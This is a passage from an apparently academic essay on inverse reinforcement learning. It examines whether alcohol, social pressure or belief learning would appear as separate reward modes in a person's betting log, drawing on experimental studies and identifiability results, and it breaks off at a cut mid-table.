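Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about choice still lead to a usable reward. In their framework, a person's true reward R* produces behaviour through some process g, but the analyst assumes a different process f. With unlimited data, the analyst arrives at a reward R_H that satisfies

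f(R_H) = g(R*).

One of their tests is whether R_H ranks all possible policies in the same order as R*. They prove that two rewards give the same ranking only if they differ in no more than three ways. One reward can be a positive multiple of the other. It can also include the γ Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s) term described earlier, or assign different rewards to an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward.

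A wrong value for choice consistency passes this test because it only multiplies the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for the Boltzmann policy. In the betting example, declining ranks above accepting at both −0.69 and −1.39, so the analyst gets the person's preference right in each mode. The analyst goes wrong by comparing the modes and treating the difference in size as a change in values, because the theorem does not cover that comparison.

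It also assumes that consistency is the same in every situation. Suppose the person values bets at home at 1.39 and bets in the pub at 2, but drinking halves their consistency in the pub. They accept 80% of the home bets and only 73% of the pub bets. An analyst who fits one reward with one consistency would wrongly conclude that they prefer the home bets.

A wrong discount factor is more serious. Skalse and Abate (2023) report in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that none of the standard models of choice is robust to it, or to wrong assumptions about what each action leads to. The second weakness is a problem if drink changes the person's beliefs. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends the discounting result to a wide class of models and shows that even a tiny error removes the guarantee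 of learning a reward close to the true one. These are worst-case results, so a small error may do little harm in a particular app.

A large error could easily do harm, though. Suppose the person chooses between a bonus worth 4 now and one worth 5 three offers later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later bonus is worth 4.29 now, and they wait for it 57% of the time. If drinking lowers the discount factor to 0.80, the later bonus is worth only 2.56 now, and they wait 19% of the time. An analyst who keeps the factor at 0.95 and the immediate bonus at 4 has to lower the value of the later bonus from 5 to about 3 to fit these choices. The fitted reward then wrongly predicts that the drunk person would prefer the smaller bonus even if both were available at once.

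### Alcohol myopia

According to alcohol myopia theory, alcohol narrows attention to the most noticeable features of a situation, so people think less about less obvious or more distant ones. A drunk person may still dislike losing money but think little about the loss because the possible win is more noticeable.

In the betting example, a change in attention could explain the whole difference between the sober and drunk modes, even if the person still valued winning and losing exactly as before. Suppose the sober value of accepting a bet, −1.39, is the sum of +2.00 from the possible win and −3.39 from the likely loss. If drink reduces the weight on the loss to about a third, the total becomes 0.85 and the acceptance rate rises to 70%.

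The theory also implies that drink could make people more cautious. If the app displayed the likely loss in large red figures and the jackpot in small print, drink might reduce the weight on the win instead. If the win had a third of its normal weight, the total would be −2.72 and the person would accept only 6% of offers. A drunk mode with one fixed reward could fit the behaviour on either screen but not on both.

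### What people do after drinking

Some laboratory studies have found that alcohol makes people take more risks, but others have found little or no effect. In *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*, participants stated the lowest price at which they would sell each of ten lotteries. The lotteries' expected value averaged 22 euros, and participants asked for an average of 1.34 euros less, which shows slight risk aversion. The gap averaged 1.64, 0.59 and 1.54 euros in the three treatment groups, differences the researchers considered minor.

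Other researchers have asked whether drunk people's choices are consistent. To save effort, a drunk person might compare bets first by jackpot size and consider the odds only when the jackpots are similar. They could then prefer bet A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can represent.

Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar…*, looked for contradictions of this kind among people in a bar. People well above the legal alcohol limit for driving chose about as consistently as sober people. If alcohol mainly made choices more random, contradictions should have been more common among the drunk people. Alcohol could still have changed what people wanted, because someone can have different preferences for an evening and follow them consistently.

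Burghart and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on attitudes to risk. Men's attitudes did not vary with their blood alcohol. Women were more cautious than men at low alcohol levels but more willing to take risks at higher ones. The pattern in women looks more like a change in reward than a fall in consistency, but it is only a correlation, and women who enjoy risk may also drink more.

### Alcohol, mood and learning from rewards

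In *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning*, Dora, Sullivan-Toole and colleagues (2025) gave 160 adults a task in which they had to learn which options paid. They randomly assigned the adults to four groups of 40, which differed in whether they drank alcohol and whether they looked at upsetting or neutral photographs. All the participants drank at least once a week and drank heavily at least once a month.

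The alcohol groups drank vodka and orange juice in a room that looked like a bar. The two groups averaged breath alcohol concentrations of 0.060% and 0.058%, close to the target of 0.06%. Everyone then played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which they drew 100 cards from four decks. Two decks offered large gains but even larger losses, so they lost money over time. The other two had smaller gains and losses but made a profit over time.

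In the final 60 draws, alcohol reduced the number of cards people took from the profitable decks by about 8, with a 95% interval of 3 to 13. Negative mood reduced it by about 5, but the interval ranged from a reduction of 10 to almost no change.

#### Where the model placed the change

The researchers fitted a model in which people update their expectation E of a deck after each outcome x:

E_new = E_old + A(x − E_old).

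The learning rate A is the fraction of the surprise that goes into the new expectation. The model has separate learning rates for gains and losses. It also tracks how often each deck wins and how much people tend to repeat earlier choices. The table shows the average learning rates in the four groups.

| Group | Learning rate for gains | Learning rate for losses |
|---|---|---|
| No alcohol, neutral mood | 0.167 | 0.091 |
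| No alcohol, negative mood | 0.307 | 0.095 |
| Alcohol, neutral mood | 0.324 | 0.103 |
| Alcohol, negative mood | 0.345 | 0.088 |

Alcohol raised the learning rate for gains by 0.13 (interval 0.05 to 0.21), and negative mood raised it by 0.12 (interval 0.04 to 0.20). Neither had a clear effect on the learning rate for losses.

To see how this affects choices, suppose a deck pays 100 points five times in a row and then takes away 250. A player who begins by expecting nothing and learns from gains at a rate of 0.167 expects about 60 points after the five wins. A drunk player who learns from gains at a rate of 0.324 expects about 86. If both learn from losses at a rate of 0.1, the loss lowers their expectations to about 29 and 52. The drunk player still expects more from the deck because the earlier wins raised their expectations more, not because they learn less from losses.

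#### What this means for inferred rewards

The fitted change was in learning, but ordinary IRL would fit it as a change in reward. Suppose a person takes 35 of 60 cards from the profitable decks when sober and 27 when drunk. In a model without learning, the value of those decks relative to the others falls from 0.34 to −0.20, as though the person now preferred to lose money. In the learning model, the person wants to win money in both states but forms different expectations about which decks are profitable.

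This also affects when an episode ends. If someone learns too much from a lucky bet while drunk, they may still expect the next morning that this kind of bet will pay, so their betting could remain unusual after the drug has stopped affecting how they learn.

A higher learning rate for gains is also not enough to identify alcohol as the cause, because negative mood had almost the same effect without any drink. Alcohol might be harder to detect when people are in a negative mood, since it raised their average learning rate by only 0.04, compared with 0.16 for people in a neutral mood. Dora and colleagues did not find clear evidence of this interaction, but they could not rule it out, as their estimate was −0.08 with an interval from −0.19 to 0.03.

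*Altered Risk-Based Decision Making following Adolescent Alcohol Use* (Clark, Nasrallah and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern in rats that had consumed alcohol when young. The rats valued rewards normally but learned too quickly, and only from outcomes that were better than expected, not from worse ones. In a simulation, this imbalance alone reproduced their risky choices. If the same is true of people, the pattern could reflect years of past drinking instead of a drink that evening.

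#### Could the change have been in reward after all?

The learning model has no separate parameter for how much a person values money or for how consistent their choices are overall. If alcohol had changed either of these, the change could only have shown up in other parameters, possibly the learning rates. The experiment therefore shows that a change in learning can explain the choices, but it does not rule out a change in what people valued.

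Dora and colleagues discuss an earlier alcohol experiment that used a different model, with a single learning rate for gains and losses and a parameter for how strongly people weighted one against the other. Alcohol did not change the learning rate but increased sensitivity to gains and reduced sensitivity to losses. Dora and colleagues suggest that both analyses may have detected the same underlying effect. If so, whether alcohol appears to change learning or something closer to reward depends partly on which parameters the researcher includes in the model.

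Although participants were randomly assigned, some of the effect may come from expecting to be drunk, because the researchers told them whether their drink contained alcohol and did not use a placebo. They tested only one dose, at its peak. They compared different people, whereas an analyst of the betting log needs to know how one person changes between sober and drunk evenings.

### Long-term cocaine use and longer modes

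A drug could also change how long people stay in a mode without changing the rewards in any of them. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* (Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in two monkeys, tested in 89 sessions before regular cocaine use began and 58 after. In each trial, a monkey chose among three pictures that differed in colour and shape. One colour or shape earned a reward, and this rule changed without warning after 15 correct choices.

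The monkeys gave themselves cocaine for three hours a day, five days a week, for six to seven weeks. Afterwards, the share of their errors that came from sticking to something they had just chosen rose by 7.7 percentage points. Yet their overall accuracy rose by 3.6 points, because they made fewer random errors while a rule was in force. If drugs simply made choices noisier, accuracy would have fallen.

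The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which has hidden modes like those in switching-reward IRL but does not infer rewards. The model had a mode for each rule, in which the monkey always followed that rule, and an exploration mode, in which it could choose anything. The table shows the estimated chance of staying in a rule mode from one trial to the next.

| | Before cocaine | After cocaine use began |
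|---|---|---|
| Monkey B, after a reward | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Monkey B, after no reward | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Monkey C, after a reward | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Monkey C, after no reward | 0.04 | 0.11 |

If every choice earned a reward, monkey B would stay with a rule for about 45 trials on average before cocaine and about 63 afterwards. Cocaine had no significant effect on the chance of staying in the exploration mode. However, Ebitz and colleagues had fixed the model's description of what the monkeys could do in each mode, so the fitted model could only represent a change in how they moved between modes.

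The researchers tested the monkeys in the mornings and gave them cocaine in the afternoons, so that the drug was not active during the test. They were measuring a lasting effect of repeated use, rather than an episode they had induced, with a clear end after which behaviour returned to normal. In a betting log, the equivalent would be a gradual change in someone's habits over several weeks, including on days when they took nothing.

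The usual switching-reward model would also be poor at detecting such a change, because it uses one transition table for the whole record and so would average the transition probabilities from before and after the drug use. Ebitz and colleagues avoided this by fitting the sessions separately, which they could do because they knew when the cocaine use had begun.

### Can a temporary disturbance change the inferred modes?

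Priestley, Chiew and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, temporarily disturbed the brain and then looked at the inferred modes. In a task resembling the betting app, four monkeys saw a series of juice offers, each with a visible amount and chance of success, and pursued or rejected each one.

The researchers found two modes, one of high motivation and one of low. In the high mode, a monkey was more likely to pursue an offer of any given value. The monkeys also responded faster and had larger pupils in that mode, although the model had used neither measurement to find it. In simulated data, the method identified the correct mode on about 90% of trials and located roughly 85% of switches between modes to within three trials.

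Good recent offers made the monkeys more likely to be in the high mode. A person might likewise bet more freely after a series of generous odds, even when sober.

The researchers then used ultrasound to disrupt the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small area of the brainstem that produces much of the brain's serotonin. The effect lasts over an hour, so it is more like a drunk evening than the long-term effects of cocaine. For comparison, they used a sham treatment and stimulated two other brain areas. Each monkey completed five sessions under each condition.

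Disrupting the dorsal raphe nucleus made the monkeys change modes less often and spend more time in the high mode than the sham treatment did. They also adjusted their motivation less when offers became poor. The comparison with a nearby part of the cortex was less clear, because stimulating that area also reduced mode changes and the extra reduction from targeting the dorsal raphe nucleus was borderline (p = 0.051).

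Priestley and colleagues acknowledge that changes between the two modes may instead have been harder to detect after the disruption, because the modes became slightly more similar. They consider this explanation less likely because the modes remained distinct and brain scans had already linked activity in the same area to mode changes.

The disturbance made an existing mode last longer rather than creating a separate "disrupted" mode. If a drug kept someone in their usual Saturday betting mood until four in the morning, every choice might look normal for a Saturday. Only the length of the session would be unusual, so an analyst who looked for a new reward function would miss the drug's effect.

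The researchers fitted a separate model to each condition, as in the labyrinth studies, so the experiment does not show whether the algorithm could have found the disturbed sessions by itself.

### Time of day as a cause of modes

In the preprint *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, Senne, Xia and colleagues (2026) found regular changes of mode in rats that had received no drug. The 18 rats lived in the test chambers for weeks or months, where they could work at any hour on a task that required them to choose which of two lights was flashing more often. They completed 562,645 trials in total.

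The researchers chose a model with four modes. The less accurate modes were most common around the afternoon feeding time and early in the light part of the day, while the more accurate ones were most common in the dark. In one rat they described in detail, the modes included a slow, accurate "patient" mode and two faster "impulsive" ones. An observer who saw only the rat's choices might have mistaken the regular afternoon change for the effect of a drug.

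Part of the daily pattern came from the task itself, because its lights were easier to see in the dark. The researchers confirmed this by testing six rats at the same time of day with the room lights on and off. People entering the room to feed the rats may also have distracted them. For the betting app, comparing suspected drunk evenings with sober evenings at the same hour would help the analyst avoid mistaking ordinary late-night tiredness for drunkenness.

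#### What decision times add

Senne and colleagues also used how long each choice took. In their model, noisy evidence for the two options builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the animal then chooses. Errors can become more common because the evidence is weaker or because the animal waits for less of it. Choices alone may look the same in both cases.

The table illustrates the difference with the betting example, using a simple version of this model in which both thresholds are equally far from the starting point. It gives the average time spent weighing up a bet as a multiple of the sober time.

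| | Offers accepted | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Sober | 20% | 1.00 |
| Evidence half as strong | 33% | 1.11 |
| Half as much evidence needed | 33% | 0.28 |

If drinking halved the person's dislike of betting, the evidence against each bet would be weaker and they would take slightly longer to decide. If it only made them hasty, they would take less than a third of the usual time. An app that recorded how long the person took to answer each offer could therefore help to distinguish a change in reward from careless choices.

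But decision times would not separate every possibility in the original list. Senne and colleagues note that the strength of the evidence combines several things, including attention and noise in the brain. A drunk person who cared less about losing and one who barely noticed the possible loss might make the same choices at the same speed. Alcohol could also slow the person's hand on the screen, hiding some of the time saved by deciding hastily. The model has a separate parameter for such delays, but the researchers warn that it is hard to estimate and interpret.

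## Does social pressure show up as a separate reward?

Unlike alcohol, which changes the drinker's internal state, a friend who urges someone to bet changes that person's situation. Suppose the person with the betting app never drinks, but accepts 20% of offers when alone and 70% when friends urge them on. Whether switching-reward IRL finds a second reward in this behaviour depends on how the pressure works and whether the log records the pressure.

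### Approval and evidence

*Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of social influence. Normative influence means going along with others to gain their approval or avoid a penalty. Informational influence means treating others' choices as evidence about which option is better. Someone might accept a bet because their friends will cheer, or because one of them knows a lot about football.

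Normative influence adds an approval term to the reward. The value of accepting an offer relative to declining it is −1.39 when the person is alone, and it must rise to 0.85 for them to accept 70% of offers. The friends' approval must therefore be worth 2.23 (calculated from unrounded values).

Informational influence changes a person's beliefs but not their reward. Suppose a win is worth 4 to the person, a loss is worth −4, and they think the chance of winning is q. The value of accepting is 4q − 4(1 − q), or 8q − 4. It rises from −1.39 to 0.85 when q rises from about 33% to about 61%. By Bayes' rule, the friends' advice raises q by this much if the person thinks the friends are about three times as likely to recommend a bet that will win as one that will lose.

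The friends' approval and their advice would each predict the same jump from 20% to 70%, but different things would undo it. Approval matters only if the friends find out what the person did, while advice can work even if they never do. Advice should stop working once the person learns that the friend giving it is guessing. Its effect can also last beyond the evening if the person still believes that the app pays well.

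### Experiments that add a social term

In *Social signals of safety and risk confer utility and have asymmetric effects*, Chung, Christopoulos and colleagues (2015) had 70 people choose between safer and riskier gambles, sometimes alone and sometimes after seeing two other people's choices. Participants' choices shifted towards those of the other two when that pair agreed, but not when the pair disagreed. The researchers modelled this by adding a fixed amount, the "other-conferred utility", to the value of the gamble the others had chosen. They compared this model with three alternative explanations and favoured it.

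*Social Influence in Adolescent Decision-Making* (2019) gives the general form:

EU = p × V^ρ + ψ.

p is the chance of winning, V is the payoff, ρ describes the person's attitude to risk, and ψ is what the peer's choice adds. Only ψ depends on the peer, so a person can follow friends into a risky bet without any change in ρ.

The added utility could fit well whether people wanted approval or thought the others knew something, because either would raise the value of the others' choice. In a control experiment with 30 people, computer-generated choices had no effect, which makes it unlikely that people copied whatever they had just seen. The control does not show which of the two explanations is right, because a computer offers no approval and probably little evidence.

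The size of the added utility varies between people and can differ for safe and risky choices. Chung, Orloff and colleagues (2020), in *Valuation of peers’ safe choices is associated with substance-naïveté in adolescents*, gave a similar task to 78 people aged 15 to 17, 32 of whom had tried alcohol, tobacco or other drugs. They fitted one social term for peers' safe choices and another for their risky ones. Adolescents who gave more weight to peers' safe choices were less likely to have tried any of these substances, while the link with risky choices was unclear. The estimate is very imprecise, and a correlation does not establish whether listening to cautious peers kept anyone away from drugs.

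Friends can therefore reduce betting as well as increase it. Tomova and Pessoa (2018), in *Information about peer choices shapes human risky decision-making*, likewise found that information about peers' choices could lead the 52 young adults in their study to take more risk or less. In the betting log, these opposite effects could cancel out. Suppose the person accepts 20% of offers when alone, 30% with bold friends and 10% with cautious ones. If they receive equal numbers of offers with each group of friends, they accept 20% in company overall, the same as when alone.

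### Copying what an observer would choose

A person may also respond to friends who have said nothing. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* (Seon, Chung and Gläscher, 2025), 43 adults first chose alone between sure payments and gambles. They then learned to predict the choices of two partners, one cautious and one fond of risk. Finally, they faced the original gambles again, and on some trials they believed that one of the partners would later see their choice.

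Participants gambled less when they expected the cautious partner to see their choice than when they expected nobody to see it. They gambled slightly more when they expected the bold partner to see it, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.072).

The researchers compared three models. One added utility to the option the partner would probably choose, and another moved the participant's own attitude to risk. The third, which fitted best, left the participant's values alone and mixed two sets of choice probabilities:

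P(risky) = (1 − ω) P_own + ω P_partner.

The weight ω measures how much the participant relies on the partner's likely choice. In the betting example, suppose the person thinks their friend would accept 90% of offers of any kind. A weight of 0.71 on the friend's choice then raises acceptance of ordinary offers from 20% to 70%, as approval worth 2.23 does. The two models predict different acceptance rates for other kinds of bet.

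| Accepts when alone | With approval worth 2.23 | With a weight of 0.71 on the friend's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 20% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 79% |
| 98% | 99.8% | 92% |

Someone who copies a friend accepts most of the bets they dislike and turns down a few that they like. Approval for betting cannot explain the refusals, because it only makes accepting more attractive. A switching-reward method would represent the copying as a second mode, in which the value of accepting rises by 4.5 for the worst bets and falls by 1.4 for the best. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the person had adopted strange new values.

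The experiment is better evidence about the group than about individuals. When Seon and colleagues refitted the model to simulated choices, the recovered values of ω had a correlation of only 0.43 with the true ones, compared with 0.98 for attitude to risk. They think the influence was mainly normative, because the gambles had no right answer, but participants may have believed that a partner understood the task better.

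Before learning anything about their partners, participants also tended to guess that the partners would take more risks than they would themselves, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.0495). The researchers suggest that such beliefs explain why people often take more risks when others are watching. Someone with a new group of friends might wrongly assume that the friends like betting, and bet more to match them.

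### Choices made in public and in private

Researchers usually separate the two kinds of influence by comparing public with private choices. Sowden and colleagues describe Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines. In a 1956 comparison, participants followed the actors on 43% of these trials when answering aloud and on 12.5% when answering privately. People under no group pressure made errors on about 1% of trials. The drop from 43% to 12.5% suggests normative influence, and the remaining gap above 1% suggests informational influence.

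These were different groups, so Sowden and colleagues measured both effects in the same participants. Each of 21 women judged the shade of a square on a scale from 0 to 100, alongside three actors whose answers were often wrong by about 15 points. The women shifted their answers towards the actors' by 1.5 points when they typed privately and by 4.3 points when they answered aloud. On this reading, information accounts for 1.5 points and the wish to fit in for the other 2.8, although the sample was too small to show which effect was larger.

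The same subtraction would work in the betting example. Suppose the friends give their usual advice but cannot see the screen, and the person accepts 35% of offers. The value of accepting is then −0.62. The advice adds 0.77 to the solo value of −1.39, and being watched adds the remaining 1.47.

This assumes that a hidden choice is free of pressure, which may be wrong if the friends will ask about it later. Choosing a bet also differs from judging a shade of grey, which has a correct answer. *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes* (2021) reports a public–private difference for tastes too. People's ratings of abstract images moved further towards those of a higher-ranking partner, especially in public.

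A change that lasts after the group has gone suggests that people have accepted the group's view. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* (2016) tested this with 37 children who rated faces, saw other children's ratings and rated the faces again a day later. The children raised their ratings of faces that the others had rated higher, but did not change their ratings of faces that the others had rated lower.

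### Company as part of the recorded state

An analyst can treat company as part of the state, just like drunkenness. If the log contains a variable c, which is 1 when friends urge the person to bet and 0 otherwise, one fixed reward reproduces all the behaviour:

r(accept) = −1.39 + 2.23c.

The person wants the same things throughout, including their friends' approval, but can only get that approval when the friends are there.

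If the analyst deletes c, the same choices look like two modes whose rewards match those of the sober and drunk modes. Whether social pressure appears as a separate reward therefore depends on what the app records.

The variable has to measure social pressure itself. If the app detects only that friends are nearby, and they urge the person on for half of the offers made in company, the person accepts 45% of those offers. A single reward for company would fit that average, and the urging would still appear as a hidden mode. The person may also call these friends when already in the mood to bet, in which case the fitted 2.23 includes that mood as well as the friends' influence. Seon and colleagues avoided this second problem by deciding for each trial who would see the choice.

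#### Measuring what the record leaves out

Analysts can also keep a single reward and ask how much missing information would explain the behaviour. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who use treatment A for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary IRL would conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

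The method first fits one reward to the recorded information. It then holds this reward fixed and finds, for each trajectory, the smallest adjustment that makes the actions look nearly optimal. The total size of these adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

If each evening of betting is one trajectory and friends are present for 10% of offers, the first step would return the pooled value of −1.10. To match the choices fully, the second step would have to add 1.95 on evenings with friends and subtract 0.29 on the others. The penalty on large adjustments would make both adjustments smaller.

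In a simulation, an agent turned left or right at a junction according to a fact missing from the data. Ordinary IRL matched 68% of its actions near the junction, and the adjustments raised this to more than 99%. The average adjustment was 1.2 with one hidden fact and 2.7 with two independent ones. Benac and colleagues also analysed how intensive care staff treated low blood pressure. The adjustments averaged 5.6 when the model used all the recorded clinical information and 13.7 when it used only the time.

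With the full hospital data, the adjustments raised the share of matched decisions from 63% to 89%. The method fits each adjustment to the same actions it then explains, so this increase does not measure how well it predicts new decisions. The method also assumes that decision-makers are nearly optimal, which is more plausible for doctors than for gamblers. It would attribute both a drunk evening and an evening with persuasive friends to missing information, whereas switching-reward IRL would attribute both to a change of reward.

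### Separating concern for friends from the person's own reward

Friends can also affect a person's choices because the person cares what happens to them. *Social Contexts Requiring Adjudication Self- and Peer-Interest Differentially Alter Risk Preferences* (Chen, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) studied 128 people aged 11 to 22 in pairs of friends, who decided whether to give a risky option to themselves or to the friend. The model included a weight on the friend's outcome. A bettor might similarly accept an offer they dislike because a friend shares the winnings.

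Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, examine when behaviour can reveal such a weight. In their model, the reward of person i in a group of n people is

R_i = r_i + (λ_i/(n − 1)) Σ r_k.

Here r_i is the person's own (intrinsic) reward, the sum covers the others' intrinsic rewards, and λ_i is the person's altruism. A λ_i of 0 means the person ignores the others, 1 means they value the others' average reward as much as their own, and a negative value means they want the others to do badly.

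Observing people in only one group generally leaves their rewards ambiguous. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each person in two groups is enough to determine each λ exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant, provided people behave differently enough in the two groups.

A simplified version of the betting example shows why a second group helps. Suppose Anna gains 2 whenever the person bets and Ben gains 1. The person accepts 70% of offers with Anna, so accepting is worth 0.85. They could enjoy betting and not care about Anna, or dislike betting and care about her a great deal. They accept 43% of offers with Ben, so accepting is worth −0.27 there. Anna's extra gain of 1 raises the value of accepting by 1.12, so λ, the weight they put on a companion's gain, is 1.12. Subtracting twice that from 0.85 leaves an intrinsic value of −1.39. The analyst also needs to know what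 Anna and Ben gain, which Villin and Dimitrakakis infer from how all the group members behave.

The idea was tested in a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs worked each shift. On a scale where 1 is the error expected from guessing, the best method tested had an error of 0.016 for intrinsic rewards with data from all three pairs of chefs, and 0.225 with the same amount of data from only one pair.

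The proof assumes that a person's altruism is the same whoever they are with, and that people know each other's rewards. Social pressure often breaks the first assumption, as when someone gives in to Anna but not to Ben. The model also has no term for approval. A person who bets to avoid Anna's mockery may not care whether she enjoys the evening, but the fitted model could still attribute their choices to altruism.

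### Is pleasing friends one of the person's own values?

If someone wants their friends to like them, accepting a bet for that reason may serve their values. On this view, the 2.23 belongs in the same reward function as the pleasure of winning, and the analyst reports a second reward only because they did not record who was present. This is a good objection to the claim that the person's values changed. It does not rule out a manipulated episode, because the definition depends on whether pressure changed the person's choices, and without the friends they would have declined most of the offers. Whether the wish for approval deserves the same standing as their other values is a separate question.

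The objection is weaker for threats. Suppose the friends threaten to make the person walk home alone unless the person bets. The person may value money, safety and friendship as before, but can no longer refuse the bet and still get a lift home. *Behavioural Influence* draws a similar line by defining influence as something that changes how people evaluate their options, not which options they have.

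The betting log cannot distinguish a reward for accepting from a penalty for declining, because choices depend only on the difference in value between the options. A reward of 2.23 for accepting and a penalty of 2.23 for declining both give an acceptance rate of 70%. They differ in the value of facing the offer at all, which the last column gives as the smoothed maximum V with choice consistency set to 1.

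| | Value of accepting | Value of declining | Offers accepted | Value of facing the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | −1.39 | 0 | 20% | 0.22 |
| Friends reward accepting | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 1.20 |
| Friends punish declining | −1.39 | −2.23 | 70% | −1.03 |

Given the choice to face one such offer alone or with the friends, the person would choose the friends 73% of the time in the second row and 22% in the third. A record of whose company they seek or avoid could therefore help distinguish approval from threats. But people also meet friends for reasons unrelated to betting, and someone may be unable to avoid the person threatening them.

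Many cases fall between the two. A friend who sulks after a refusal both withholds approval and imposes a penalty. Which description fits better depends on how the friend would have behaved if the bet had never come up, which we cannot learn from the log.

### Constant pressure

Suppose the friends share a flat with the person and urge them to accept every offer. The person accepts 70% of offers throughout the log. Ordinary IRL returns a value of 0.85 and predicts the choices as well as any model could. The log has no change point, and a second mode would only fit noise. A manipulated episode ends by definition, so this constant pressure isn't one, but it affects far more choices than one evening of pressure would.

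The value of 0.85 could be an intrinsic value of −1.39 plus 2.23 for approval, or an intrinsic value of 0.85 with nothing added for approval. Both explanations fit the log equally well, however long it becomes. Villin and Dimitrakakis found the same ambiguity when they observed only one group.

A few choices made without pressure may not be enough to settle the question. If the friends go away for ten consecutive offers out of 1,000, the person accepts about two of them instead of seven. An analyst who knows when the friends were away gets about 5.3 nats of evidence from those choices, or odds of about 200 to one. An analyst who doesn't know has to consider nearly 1,000 places where the run could begin, and a run this unusual could easily occur by chance. If the friends went away more often, a switching-reward method might find these stretches, but the rarer mode would then be the one without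 pressure.

Friends can also exert pressure without being in the room. Participants in the experiment by Seon and colleagues changed their choices because they expected someone to see them later. If the app posted every bet to the person's friends, a variable that recorded who was nearby could be zero throughout the log even though the pressure never stopped. To learn how much of the 0.85 came from the audience, the analyst would need some bets that the app did not post.

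## When can a change of reward not be told apart from learning?

Someone who starts to accept more bets may have noticed that the bets have got better. In that case, they still want the same things and have only changed their mind about how to get them. The betting log would show the same rise in acceptances if they had started drinking, and switching-reward IRL would fit a second reward in both cases.

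### Why a changing reward can fit any behaviour

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a reward that is free to change over time can reproduce any pattern of behaviour. Suppose that at step t a person in state s takes action a with probability π_t(a|s), which may change from step to step but is never zero. The analyst can choose any value function V_t, and exactly one time-varying reward will then produce both those values and that policy:

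r_t(s,a) = (1/β) ln π_t(a|s) + V_t(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V_{t+1}(s′).

The proof is short. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so substituting this reward cancels the future terms and leaves

Q_t(s,a) = (1/β) ln π_t(a|s) + V_t(s).

It follows that exp(βQ_t(s,a)) equals π_t(a|s) exp(βV_t(s)). The action probabilities add up to 1, so these terms add up to exp(βV_t(s)) over all actions, and the smoothed maximum is V_t(s), the value the analyst chose. Dividing each term by the sum gives π_t(a|s), so the Boltzmann policy for this reward is the observed one. The only constraint is that the value after the last step must match any final payoff.

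The derivation applies regardless of why the policy changed. If a learner's choices depend on past wins and losses, the analyst can include those in the state and apply the same formula. The analyst can therefore always describe a learner with fixed values as someone whose reward keeps changing.

In the betting app, the terms in V cancel when the analyst compares the two actions, so the reward for accepting relative to declining again equals the log-odds of acceptance at each step. The reward can therefore follow any path the log-odds take.

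The analyst can avoid this result only by restricting how the reward may change. The strictest restriction is that it never changes. With n states and k actions, each step has n × k unknown rewards, but the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, so n unknowns remain free. If the reward must be the same at every step, there are still only n × k rewards to find, while each further step gives more numbers to match. Most changing policies therefore fit no such reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if one does fit, it is unique up to a constant, provided the person's actions can lead to every state and can sufficiently vary how long the person spends in each.

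This restriction can rule out a fixed reward, but that would not show that the person's values changed. The proof assumes that the person knows throughout what their actions lead to. Someone who is still learning this would usually fail the test for a constant reward, just as a drunk person would. Milder restrictions have the same weakness. For example, the algorithm that Shehab and colleagues use to find the fewest changes of reward would return one change whether the person started drinking or heard a good tip.

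### Two people with the same log

Suppose two people use the betting app. Each values a win at 4 and a loss at −4 and thinks the chance of winning is about 33%, so accepting is worth −1.39 and they accept 20% of offers. One of them then gets drunk, which adds 2.23 to the value of accepting. The other stays sober but learns that the app has improved its offers and now thinks the chance of winning is about 61%. Accepting is now worth 0.85 to both, and they accept 70% of offers.

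Suppose each accepts two of 11 offers before the change and eight of 11 after it. The model of drinking and the model of learning both give either log a probability of

0.20² × 0.80⁹ × 0.70⁸ × 0.30³,

which is about 8 in a million. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and it would still be 1 after another thousand offers at the same rates. The analyst's opinion therefore stays where it started. If they thought beforehand that drink explained three in four changes of this kind, they should still think so after reading the log.

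Learning can also look like a change of reward. If the analyst lets the person's beliefs vary freely, a belief about the chance of winning can produce any value between −4 and 4, so a sober learner with the right sequence of beliefs could produce the behaviour seen on almost any drunk evening.

### What further data would separate them

A record of the results each person had seen can help tell drink from learning. Suppose the app shows how every offer turned out, including those the person declined, and the learner moves the expected value of a bet a tenth of the way towards each result. Five wins in a row would raise the expected value from −1.39 to 0.82, close to the level in the example. Three losses would lower it to −2.09, and the person would then accept only 11% of offers. If someone starts accepting 70% of offers straight after three losses, this kind of learning cannot explain it,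 and about three choices at that rate would on average favour drink over learning by 20 to 1.

A change that follows a run of wins is harder to interpret, because people may drink to celebrate and alcohol can make wins count for more in learning. A person can also learn from things the app doesn't record, such as a newspaper's racing page, so a change that doesn't follow wins could still be due to learning.

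The analyst could instead look at what the two people do next. The table gives the expected acceptance rates in three situations, assuming that drinking alcohol makes all betting more attractive and that the lesson applies only to this app.

| | Drunk | Learned that the offers improved |
|---|---|---|
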